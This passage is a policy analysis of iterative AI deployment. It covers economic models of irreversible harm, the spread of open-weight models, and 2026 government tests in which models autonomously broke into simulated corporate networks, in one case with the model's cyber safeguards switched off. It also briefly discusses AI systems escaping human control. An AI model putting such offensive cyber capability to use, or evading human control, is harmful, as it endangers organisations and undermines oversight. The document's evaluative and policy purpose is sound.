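Ord describes how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew thought the attack was real, and men were passing out from the heat. The captain ordered the torpedo fired, and the political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough on any other submarine in the group, but the group's commander,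 Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard this one and talked the captain out of it. Ord thinks that firing the torpedo would probably have led to a full-scale American nuclear attack, but that the captain might have backed down on his own.

The incident involved the first two countries to build the bomb, so it isn't direct evidence of the danger later holders added. But it does show that each new holder adds another chain of command that may misread a signal under pressure. Some strategists reply that nuclear weapons have prevented war between great powers since 1945. If so, the bomb has reduced Ord's leading risk factor while creating a danger of its own. Ord's estimate of that danger is also lower than many people would expect. He puts the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's potential in the next hundred years at about one in 1,000, because he thinks humanity would probably survive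 even a full-scale exchange.

Nuclear weapons resemble AI in that they outlast the rivalry that produced them, and a near miss can teach people a great deal without removing the danger. But AI could spread much further. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which few organizations can make and inspectors can look for, whereas anyone with suitable computers can run a copy of a published model. AI also has far more peaceful uses, including defence against people who misuse it. The number of holders is therefore a poorer guide to the danger from AI than to the danger from bombs.

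### What OpenAI conceded in 2023

Supporters of iterative deployment have already accepted that its harms can count against it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it would change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. It described that shift as a future possibility, but listed misuse, an unsafe race and "social and economic disruptions" as downsides of deployment without placing them in the future. It did not promise to stop deploying, or say how it would measure the balance, how far the balance would have to move, or who would decide.

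OpenAI also says in the same document that developers will probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. A race makes that coordination harder. One of the harms that OpenAI acknowledges deployment could cause would therefore damage a defence the company expects to need later, which is the kind of harm the critics describe.

The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* mocks OpenAI's timing by imagining ExxonMobil issuing an excellent statement on climate change, which promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. The comparison is apt where harms accumulate, because the oil company would be adding to the problem while it waited. It is less fair to OpenAI's current models if their harms are mostly separate and small.

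Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. At about the same time, OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its own research. Pachocki's appeal to the whole industry commits OpenAI to less than the 2023 statement, which concerned the company's own plans.

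### Which harms should count

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, respond directly to Kasirzadeh in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They say the problems they want policymakers to concentrate on roughly match her accumulative category. But they blame the ordinary course of capitalism, while her account relies heavily on attackers such as cybercriminals, and they think the result is unlikely to be existential.

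They give no separate argument for that last judgement. Their case for slow adoption and resilience gives it some support, as do the Black Death and the Flash Crash. But they also maintain that nobody can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophe. If they are right, that undermines their "unlikely" as well as Ord's one in six.

Another objection is that almost anything can count as a risk factor. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a bad recipe, the cook trusts AI a little less, and years later the cook ignores a true warning from an AI system. The recipe has very slightly raised the probability of disaster. For broader causes, it can be unclear whether they raise or lower the risk. Ord lists global economic stagnation as a risk factor, but slower growth might also delay dangerous technologies. Counting only the danger also undervalues a technology that could help humanity achieve its potential,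 a problem that EA Forum's *Total existential risk* illustrates with AI.

Critics can meet the objection by accepting a stricter standard. A harm should count against a release, as a risk-raising harm, only if it passes four checks:

1. Withholding the release, or making it in a different form, would have prevented the harm.
2. The critic can name the defence that the harm weakens and the kind of later failure that this defence would have helped to contain.
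3. The defence will still be weaker when the next dangerous system arrives.
4. The critic can estimate how much the chance of catastrophe rises, after subtracting what the release does to improve safety, and the increase is large enough to change the decision.

The bad recipe fails the last check. Antibiotic resistance is a terrible harm and passes the first three checks, but humanity lived without antibiotics until the 1940s, so resistance alone probably adds little to the chance of extinction. In the invented example of the release that gave criminals a lasting new tool, a fall in containment to 88% would also fail the last check, because the lessons from the release outweighed it, but a fall to 80% would pass.

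Critics will often find the first check hard to satisfy, because a rival might have released a similar system a few months later. The last check will rarely give a precise figure, but a rough range is enough if even its low end would change the decision. Developers who say that what they learn from a release will outweigh its harms need an estimate too, and they usually have better data for making one.

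## How much irreversibility changes the decision to deploy

The risk of permanent damage affects when to release a system as well as whether to release it. A developer who can withdraw a system that turns out badly risks little by trying it, but one who can't may do better to wait until people know more. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, but two recent models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite recommendations, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

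### What it is worth to wait

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Sunstein gives the example of an investor who might buy land with gold under it even when mining would cost more than the gold is worth, because the owner can start digging if mining gets cheaper.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned the idea into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should accept some burden now to keep the option of preventing it later. For climate change, Sunstein thinks this may mean cutting emissions early. For AI, it would mean delaying or limiting a release. Because regulation can cause irreversible harm too, the principle gives a reason to preserve flexibility but doesn't settle how much to give up for it.

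Economists usually analyze such choices by imagining a planner who counts the gains and harms to everyone. Suppose a system brings a gain of 1 in each of two periods and has a 20% chance of also doing damage of 4 in each. Nobody can withdraw it after release, and results in the second period count for 90% as much as results in the first. Releasing it now yields 0.2 on average in the first period (1 minus 20% of 4) and 0.18 in the second, or 0.38 in all. Waiting until the second period yields only 0.18, so waiting looks like a mistake.

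But suppose researchers will find out during the first period, without any release, whether the system is harmful. The planner can then release the system only if it is safe, which has an 80% chance. Releasing a safe system is worth 1, or 0.9 after discounting. Waiting is therefore worth 0.72, nearly twice the value of releasing now.

A planner who forgot about the research would therefore undervalue waiting by 0.54. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend this correction, which Fisher had introduced with the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1974. They stress that it always counts in favour of waiting but isn't always large enough to justify it. If the chance of harm is 10%, waiting for the research is worth 0.81, but releasing now is worth 1.14. In this example, immediate release is better whenever the chance of harm is below about 15%.

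### If the lessons come with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Their examples include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks that disrupt production. Society survives all of these, but some sectors may be unable to switch back. They suggest, for instance, that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students.

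As years pass without a disaster, the planner grows more confident that none is coming. In the numerical example, the planner starts out seeing a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. The planner lets the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and adds others as confidence grows. The example assumes that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. On these figures, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

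If the technology grows 1.8 percentage points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth can call for slower adoption. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-improving technology would do more harm if it went wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. This result holds only where damage would exceed what the technology produces. Where the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption, though adoption should still be gradual.

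All of this caution comes from irreversibility. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner weighs the immediate gain in each sector against an expected loss multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back. If every sector could switch back, the planner would have no such loss to weigh and would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. In their example, adoption would happen almost at once instead of over 40 to 60 years.

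They assume that the planner learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people more, or might increase the danger, but leave both possibilities for later work.

### If the lessons come only from use

Fisher and Hanemann had already distinguished the two kinds of learning. In "independent" learning, information comes from somewhere other than the project, as when biologists study the medicinal properties of plants in a forest that a company wants to clear. In "dependent" learning, it comes only from going ahead, as when someone has to drill a well to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast to be worth extracting. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

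Supporters of iterative deployment generally think that learning about AI depends on deploying it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

The economist Joshua Gans built a model on this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He argues that laboratory studies can reveal the direct effects of AI, but that effects which depend on how people change their behaviour will be hard to find this way. For example, generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, but over a longer period it might also give them new, personalized ways to learn. After a short trial, a regulator could block a system that would have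 done more good than harm. A social media algorithm could also look harmless in a test but have wider effects once everyone used it.

Gans's model has two periods. Fully deploying AI brings a gain b in each period, and if the AI is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes the AI is harmful with probability µ and discounts second-period results by a factor δ. The planner chooses a scale of release, x, from 0 (no release) to 1 (release to everyone). If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals x, so a release to 30% of users reveals the harm 30% of the time and a full release always reveals it.

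Suppose first that the planner can withdraw the AI. Full deployment is then worth

b − µd + δ(1−µ)b.

The first two terms are the average result in the first period. The last term is the gain in the second period if the AI proved safe. If it proved harmful, the planner withdraws it and gets nothing. The total is positive when

µ < (1+δ)b / (d+δb).

With the numbers from the earlier example (b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9), this cutoff is 39%. If the planner learned nothing from use, it would be b/d, or 25%. Between 25% and 39%, the planner expects to lose in the first period but deploys anyway to find out whether the AI is safe. At a 30% chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second.

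A partial release is never the best choice in this case. Below 39%, the planner either would deploy even without learning anything or would need to learn something first. In the second case, a release too small to change the planner's mind brings only losses, and beyond that size, larger releases keep getting better up to full scale.

Now suppose that the planner can't withdraw the AI. If the AI proves harmful, the planner can still refuse to expand it but is stuck with the harm already under way. Provided the planner would expand to everyone after a quiet first period, a release of scale x is worth

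(x+δ)(b−µd) + δµ(d−b)x(1−x).

The first part is the result the planner would expect without learning anything. The second part is the value of learning. The planner discovers harm with probability µx, and the discovery spares the remaining 1−x of users a net loss of d−b each. This value is greatest when x is one half. It is zero when x is 1, because the planner discovers the harm after everyone has the AI and nobody can give it up.

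The slope of this expression with respect to x shows how far to go. It stays positive all the way to full release only if µ is no more than b/((1+δ)d − δb), which is 15% here. Above that, the best scale is

x = 1/2 + (b−µd) / (2δµ(d−b)).

The planner then has to check that this partial release is worth more than doing nothing. Its value falls to zero when the chance of harm reaches about 29%. Just below that point, the best release covers about 41% of users, and just above it the planner releases nothing.

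The table gives the best scale of release in the first period.

| Chance the AI is harmful | Use teaches nothing | Use teaches, planner can withdraw | Use teaches, planner can't withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | everyone | everyone | everyone |
| 20% | everyone | everyone | 69% |
| 28% | nobody | everyone | 42% |
| 35% | nobody | everyone | nobody |
| 45% | nobody | nobody | nobody |

Gans's January 2024 draft prints two cutoffs that differ from these. The cutoff for AI that the planner can withdraw has a minus sign where the payoff requires a plus, which would allow full deployment up to a 61% chance of harm, where the payoff is about −1.1. The upper cutoff for AI that the planner can't withdraw comes to 33%, the point at which the planner would stop expanding even after a quiet first period, but the plan as a whole already loses value from 29%. The errors don't affect Gans's main conclusion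 that if people learn about harm by using AI, there is generally a case for speeding up adoption, and a stronger one when they can reverse it. The abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), repeats this conclusion. Economic Policy's summary for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head".

That description fits better when the planner can withdraw the AI than when nobody can. Irreversibility cuts the highest acceptable chance of harm for full deployment from 39% to 15%. Partial release can still be better than waiting, because a planner who waits learns nothing. At a 20% chance of harm, a planner who would otherwise have deployed fully holds back about a third of the release. At 28%, a planner who would have deployed nothing if use taught nothing releases to 42% of users to learn more.

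### How much use it takes to learn

These scales are large because Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that the practical advice depends on this relationship, and that we may learn most of what there is to learn from the first small step.

In the irreversible example with a 20% chance of harm, the best release under Gans's assumption covers 69% of users and is worth 0.43. If a release to 10% of users were enough to reveal any harm, that smaller release would be worth 0.69, almost as much as the 0.72 from laboratory research that needs no release. It would also be worthwhile at a 35% chance of harm, where Gans's planner releases nothing. So even if developers must deploy to learn, that may justify only a small deployment.

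Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that can release an AI to a limited group, where the chance of learning something useful rises with the size of the group until it reaches certainty. They find limited testing valuable when uncertainty is high and the developer can reverse the deployment. They also find that developers won't choose the right amount of testing on their own, because they don't bear all the harm and may be more optimistic than everyone else. A regulator should therefore be able to require a limited trial and then decide whether to permit wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of a developer limiting use to learn about risks.

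Gans makes a similar recommendation in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate, May 2024). He accepts that AI's unintended consequences may be difficult to reverse, but he rejects a pause and calls for more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

Reducing the damage is another way to make release safer. Gans suggests spending in advance on social security, cybersecurity and trusted sources of information. If such spending halved the damage in the example from 4 to 2, the cutoff for full irreversible deployment would rise from 15% to 34%. The same calculation counts against releases that weaken these defences, because the cutoff would fall below 10% if damage rose to 6.

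### When the harm outlasts the product

Harm often continues after an AI is withdrawn, unlike in Gans's reversible case, where withdrawal ends it. A company can quickly shut down a hosted model, but criminals can keep using a method of fraud they learned from it.

Neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman include a later catastrophe that an early release makes more likely. Adding one to Gans's model takes a single extra term. Suppose that if the AI is harmful, deploying it raises the chance of a later catastrophe by Δp, even if the planner then withdraws it. Suppose too that the catastrophe would cost L. Full deployment is now worth

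b − µd + δ(1−µ)b − δµΔpL,

and it beats never deploying when

µ < (1+δ)b / (d+δb+δΔpL).

Suppose L is 1,000, so the loss from the catastrophe is a thousand times the value of one period of AI use. If deployment adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the cutoff falls from 39% to 33%. If it adds a full point, the cutoff falls to 14%, slightly stricter than the 15% cutoff for AI that the planner can never withdraw. So being able to shut a system down is little reassurance if its misuse raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point.

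These cutoffs are upper limits, because they compare full deployment only with never deploying. A smaller or later release might be better still.

Only the product of Δp and L affects the result. With L at a million, a rise of one thousandth of a percentage point lowers the cutoff to 14%. Someone who values humanity's whole future very highly can therefore make almost any release look unacceptable, even when the added probability of losing it is too small to measure. The cutoff is just as sensitive to a fall in the chance of catastrophe. If the lessons from a harmful release lowered that chance by 0.1 points, the cutoff would rise to 48%. Whether Δp is positive or negative matters a great deal, and neither side can assume its own answer.

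The extra term applies only when the AI proves harmful, but some lasting effects don't depend on that. A safe and popular product can speed up a race between developers. If a release raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points whether or not the AI proves harmful, the cutoff falls to 20%. If it raises the chance by a full percentage point, deployment isn't worth it even when the planner is certain the product itself is safe.

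### Learning and damage over many generations

Two periods are too few to show how harms accumulate. A simpler calculation follows the risk of catastrophe from one generation of AI to the next. Let l be the share of that risk that learning removes each time, and let h be the proportion that lasting damage adds. Each generation's risk is then the previous one's multiplied by

r = (1−l)(1+h).

Suppose that the first generation carries a 1% risk and that developers learn enough each time to remove a fifth of it.

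| Lasting damage per generation (h) | r | Risk from the tenth generation alone | Total risk over ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 5% | 23% |

Learning is the same in all three rows, so a developer who looked only at what each release taught would see equally good progress in each.

Deployment breaks even when h equals l/(1−l). If learning removes 20% of the risk, lasting damage can raise the remaining risk by up to 25% before deployment makes things worse overall. If learning removes only 10%, the limit is about 11%. In the earlier example of a release that gave criminals a lasting new tool, l was 20%. Containment fell from 90% to 80%, which doubled the chance of an uncontained failure, so h was 100% and r was 1.6. When containment fell only to 88%, h was 20% and r was 0.96.

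If r stays below 1, total risk levels off below 100%, however many generations follow. At 0.8 it never reaches 5%, which supports the defender's view that a technology can do permanent harm in every generation and still become safe enough to live with. At 0.99, though, the total eventually approaches 63%. If r is exactly 1, catastrophe is certain in the long run, but the total takes 100 generations to reach 63%. At 1.2, the risk from the 26th generation alone would be 95%.

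Nobody has measured l or h for AI, and neither is likely to stay constant. Developers may learn the easy lessons first, which would make l shrink over time. Each system's greater capability may also add risk unrelated to earlier damage, so r could exceed 1 even when h is zero. But a serious but survivable accident could also sharply lower r by prompting much stronger safeguards, as thalidomide did for drugs.

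### Learning when a mistake may be final

Computer scientists face the same problem when they design AI systems that learn by acting. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. Under that assumption, the learner can try everything and make up for early mistakes later, but a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

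A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty with irreversible choices. A learner has two possible actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner can find out which is which only by choosing. No method can guarantee a good result without some further assumption.

Their solution is to give the learner a mentor. In an unfamiliar situation, the learner can ask what the mentor would do and follow the answer. It also applies what it has learned to similar situations, less reliably as the similarity decreases. Under these and some standard technical assumptions, they prove that the learner's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both shrink towards zero over time, even though some errors are permanent and the learner is never reset.

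The proof shows that avoiding irreparable errors doesn't require giving up on learning, but the guaranteed improvement can be very slow. It slows further as the number of dimensions, n, increases, meaning that situations can differ in more ways. Total shortfall may grow in proportion to time raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Halving the guaranteed average shortfall therefore takes 16 times as long with one dimension and about four million times as long with ten.

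The result also depends on having a competent mentor. A surgeon can supervise a surgical robot, and a driver can take over from a car, so the result supports using AI in jobs where people already know what a good decision looks like. When a developer releases an AI more capable than any before it, nobody has handled such a system, so the developer has no equivalent mentor. The assumption that lessons carry over between similar situations is also close to the fourth premise of iterative deployment, that fixes carry over to the next system.

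Plaut and colleagues don't think developers can avoid irreversible errors by training AI entirely in laboratories where every error is recoverable, because they expect sufficiently general systems to meet real-world situations that no laboratory included. On this point they are closer to Gans than to Acemoglu and Lensman, but their remedy is supervision when the system is unsure, which wide release does not provide.

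### What the models leave out

In Gans's model, any harm that comes to light is unmistakable, and a first period with no observed harm always makes the planner more confident. That confidence may be misplaced when damage builds up slowly or nobody thinks to look for it. Leaded petrol, for example, would have seemed safe after the first period. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner also treats each year without observed harm as evidence of safety, but starts out cautious.

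The planners also know how large the gains and damage would be, and they begin with a definite probability of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can give such a probability for AI catastrophe. But Acemoglu and Lensman note that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large makes a longer delay optimal, even when the expected damage is small. Their planner is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, and they acknowledge that aversion to risk could change the results greatly. They also say that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse, which their model doesn't allow for.

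The most important simplification in the models is that one planner decides for everyone. A real developer has rivals, so withholding a system gives it less time to learn than it would have in the models. The planner also controls every copy of the technology, so "reversible" means that the technology goes out of use when the planner withdraws it. But if other people have copies, or have learned to build their own, the capability remains available after a developer withdraws its product.

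## Whether the spread of AI capabilities can be undone or defended against

The developer of a hosted model can monitor its users, ban some of them, repair the safeguards when someone gets around them, and withdraw the model altogether. A developer who publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) permanently gives up these options. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that anyone can then copy the model, pass it on, run it on private machines and remove its safeguards. AISI also lists benefits of open models, including that users can keep their data private, that no provider can change or retire a model they depend on, and that some safety research needs access to the weights.

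Nobody can take back a method either, once criminals have learned it from a chatbot or researchers have published it. Chip supply is easier to control. A government can restrict future sales and later lift the restriction, although it has little power over chips buyers already own.

Oversight doesn't always reflect whether a model's release can be undone. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly doesn't cover open models so far. If so, the reviews leave out the models that no one can withdraw after release.

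### How far open models trail the best closed ones

In the latest estimate, from 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight models*). That is how much earlier the best closed models had reached the score of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber ability. On Epoch's general index, the average gap since January 2026 was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

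AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran models through "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

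*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed the frontier by eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so public scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

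Attackers also pay less if they settle for an older level of ability. At the developers' list prices, a long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

### Whether one release makes a difference

A developer accused of spreading a dangerous capability can reply that someone else would have spread it anyway. Uren (2026) argued in a Lawfare newsletter in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Anthropic's Claude Mythos moot.

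AISI's results allow a rough check of this reply for GLM-5.2. Without GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in AISI's tests would have been V4-Pro. On the short tasks, V4-Pro matched closed models from November 2025, and GLM-5.2 matched those from February 2026. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was due to have its weights published at the end of July. If Kimi K3 turned out as capable as GLM-5.2, then Z.ai's release, though it can't be undone, only gave attackers the stronger model one or two months early.

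This calculation takes the other developers' releases as given. Z.ai could excuse its own release by pointing to Kimi K3, and the makers of Kimi K3 could point to Z.ai. Each would be right that its own contribution was small, but together they would have given the capability to everyone. A government that could influence all of them would face a different choice.

Hosted models may also speed up the spread, because a developer with access to a stronger model can train its own model on the stronger one's answers, a practice called distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) treats a crackdown on distillation as a threat to Chinese developers, which suggests that some of their progress depended on other companies' deployments. Selling access to frontier models has therefore probably shortened the lag. But the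 cost of reproducing a given level of ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it, so rivals would eventually have reached the same level anyway.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers took software that security testers had built to rehearse break-ins and ran it with cheap open models or with hosted models they reached through illegally resold access. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

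Critics of iterative deployment can cite this as a permanent harm that has already begun, since nobody can take the open models away from the attackers. But the NCSC also mentioned resold access, which a hosting company can cut off once it discovers the resale, and the NCSC did not say how much each source contributed.

Defenders of iterative deployment can point out that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC said the tools were noisy and easy to detect, and that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Organisations can learn from this that they are able to protect themselves, which is the kind of lesson iterative deployment should produce, but they may not act on it. The NCSC has given much the same advice for years, and attackers were still finding forgotten keys and unprotected connections between systems.

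Japan's figures point to a sharper rise. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, a rise of about eightfold in the daily rate. AI may have contributed to many of these breaches, but a count of reports can't show how many, and a single flaw in a widely used product can lead to hundreds of reports. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that attacks increased than that open models caused the increase.

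AISI's tests show what the strongest models could do in the same year. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", as The Decoder reported. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network that its designers had checked for security and built without any deliberate way to break in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the design, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) summarises the result. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

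The time between the two results was just under eight months, slightly longer than the lag of open models. By the time attackers can freely run something like the April model, companies may already need protection against something much stronger. That supports the critics. Defenders of iterative deployment answer that AISI discovered the newer model's capability in a simulation, while the model was still on OpenAI's servers. The NCSC responded at once with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

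### Whether the spread makes later systems more dangerous

More computer break-ins would be a serious harm, but they don't necessarily raise the risk of catastrophe. An AI system strong enough to threaten human control would have little use for the older open models that criminals run today, because it could do better itself. Today's attacks affect that risk more through defenders, whom they could either strengthen or weaken.

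Attacks could exhaust the people and budgets needed in a later emergency, but they could also force repairs that would still be in place then. The NCSC's chief executive said in early November that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run, had received more than a thousand security fixes in one month. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that defences against misuse, such as better-protected infrastructure, would also protect people against an AI that acted against its developer's wishes. If they are right, a rise in AI-assisted crime might lower the later risk by prompting companies to fix what they had neglected.

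The habit of publishing weights poses a more direct danger. If developers keep publishing open models six or seven months behind the frontier, then that long after the first model that could help someone kill millions of people, anyone could have one as capable. This could happen even if no earlier open release had done lasting damage.

### The case against nonproliferation

One response is nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Governments could license developers, restrict chip exports or ban open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would fail. Many organisations have already published their code, data and training methods, and a wealthy state can easily afford to train a model. Malicious developers would ignore a licence requirement. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computing facilities, so enforcement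 would become more intrusive and less effective. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even nuclear controls, which could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, required decades of diplomacy.

They also think a policy that did work would be dangerous. If only a few companies could build advanced models, most products would depend on the same few, and one flaw could expose all of those products. Computer worms spread this way in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on keeping models secret would also be badly prepared if someone stole a model's weights. And only the companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

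Part of this case depends on their claim that AI helps defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because defenders can search their own systems first. They allow that restrictions might make sense if the balance changed, and there is some evidence that it has. According to Martin, David Chismon of the NCSC recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, but in the same article Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

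Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such releases cautiously for now and being ready to change course. A government could later stop new releases, but it couldn't recall models already published, so their recommendation is one of the few policies that people can't fully reverse.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who once served on OpenAI's board, agrees that indefinite nonproliferation would fail but thinks its opponents often end their analysis there. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes two targets for policy. One is the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any given time. Officials can find these systems because they will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. The other is a fixed level of ability, such as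 the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, and misuse by terrorists is a problem of this kind. That level of ability gets cheaper every year, and within a couple of years it may run on a good gaming computer.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, this could mean training the operators of water and power systems, putting the newest AI into security products before attackers have anything similar, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner stresses that she is not an expert in either field and offers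 these as illustrations.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, since limiting its spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Toner adds a time limit to this work. People can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases a little, or by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier so that they can start preparing sooner.

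Toner acknowledges that the buffer might be too short or that several threats might arrive together. A new technique could also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

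### How defenders used the time after April 2026

Anthropic announced its AI model Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered it so dangerous that it began an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, had early access to the model. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to Mozilla's improved methods of directing them and filtering their reports.

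Selected defenders had exclusive access to such a tool only briefly. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records that sceptics soon noted that it equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, so OpenAI could still watch for misuse.

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers gained a strong model that nobody could monitor. It was the leading open model for cybersecurity by mid-October, a little over six months after 7 April. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. The programmer jyn credits the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak with helping organisations fix flaws before this ability became public, but warns that almost anyone can now run attacks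 continuously with a smaller version of the model.

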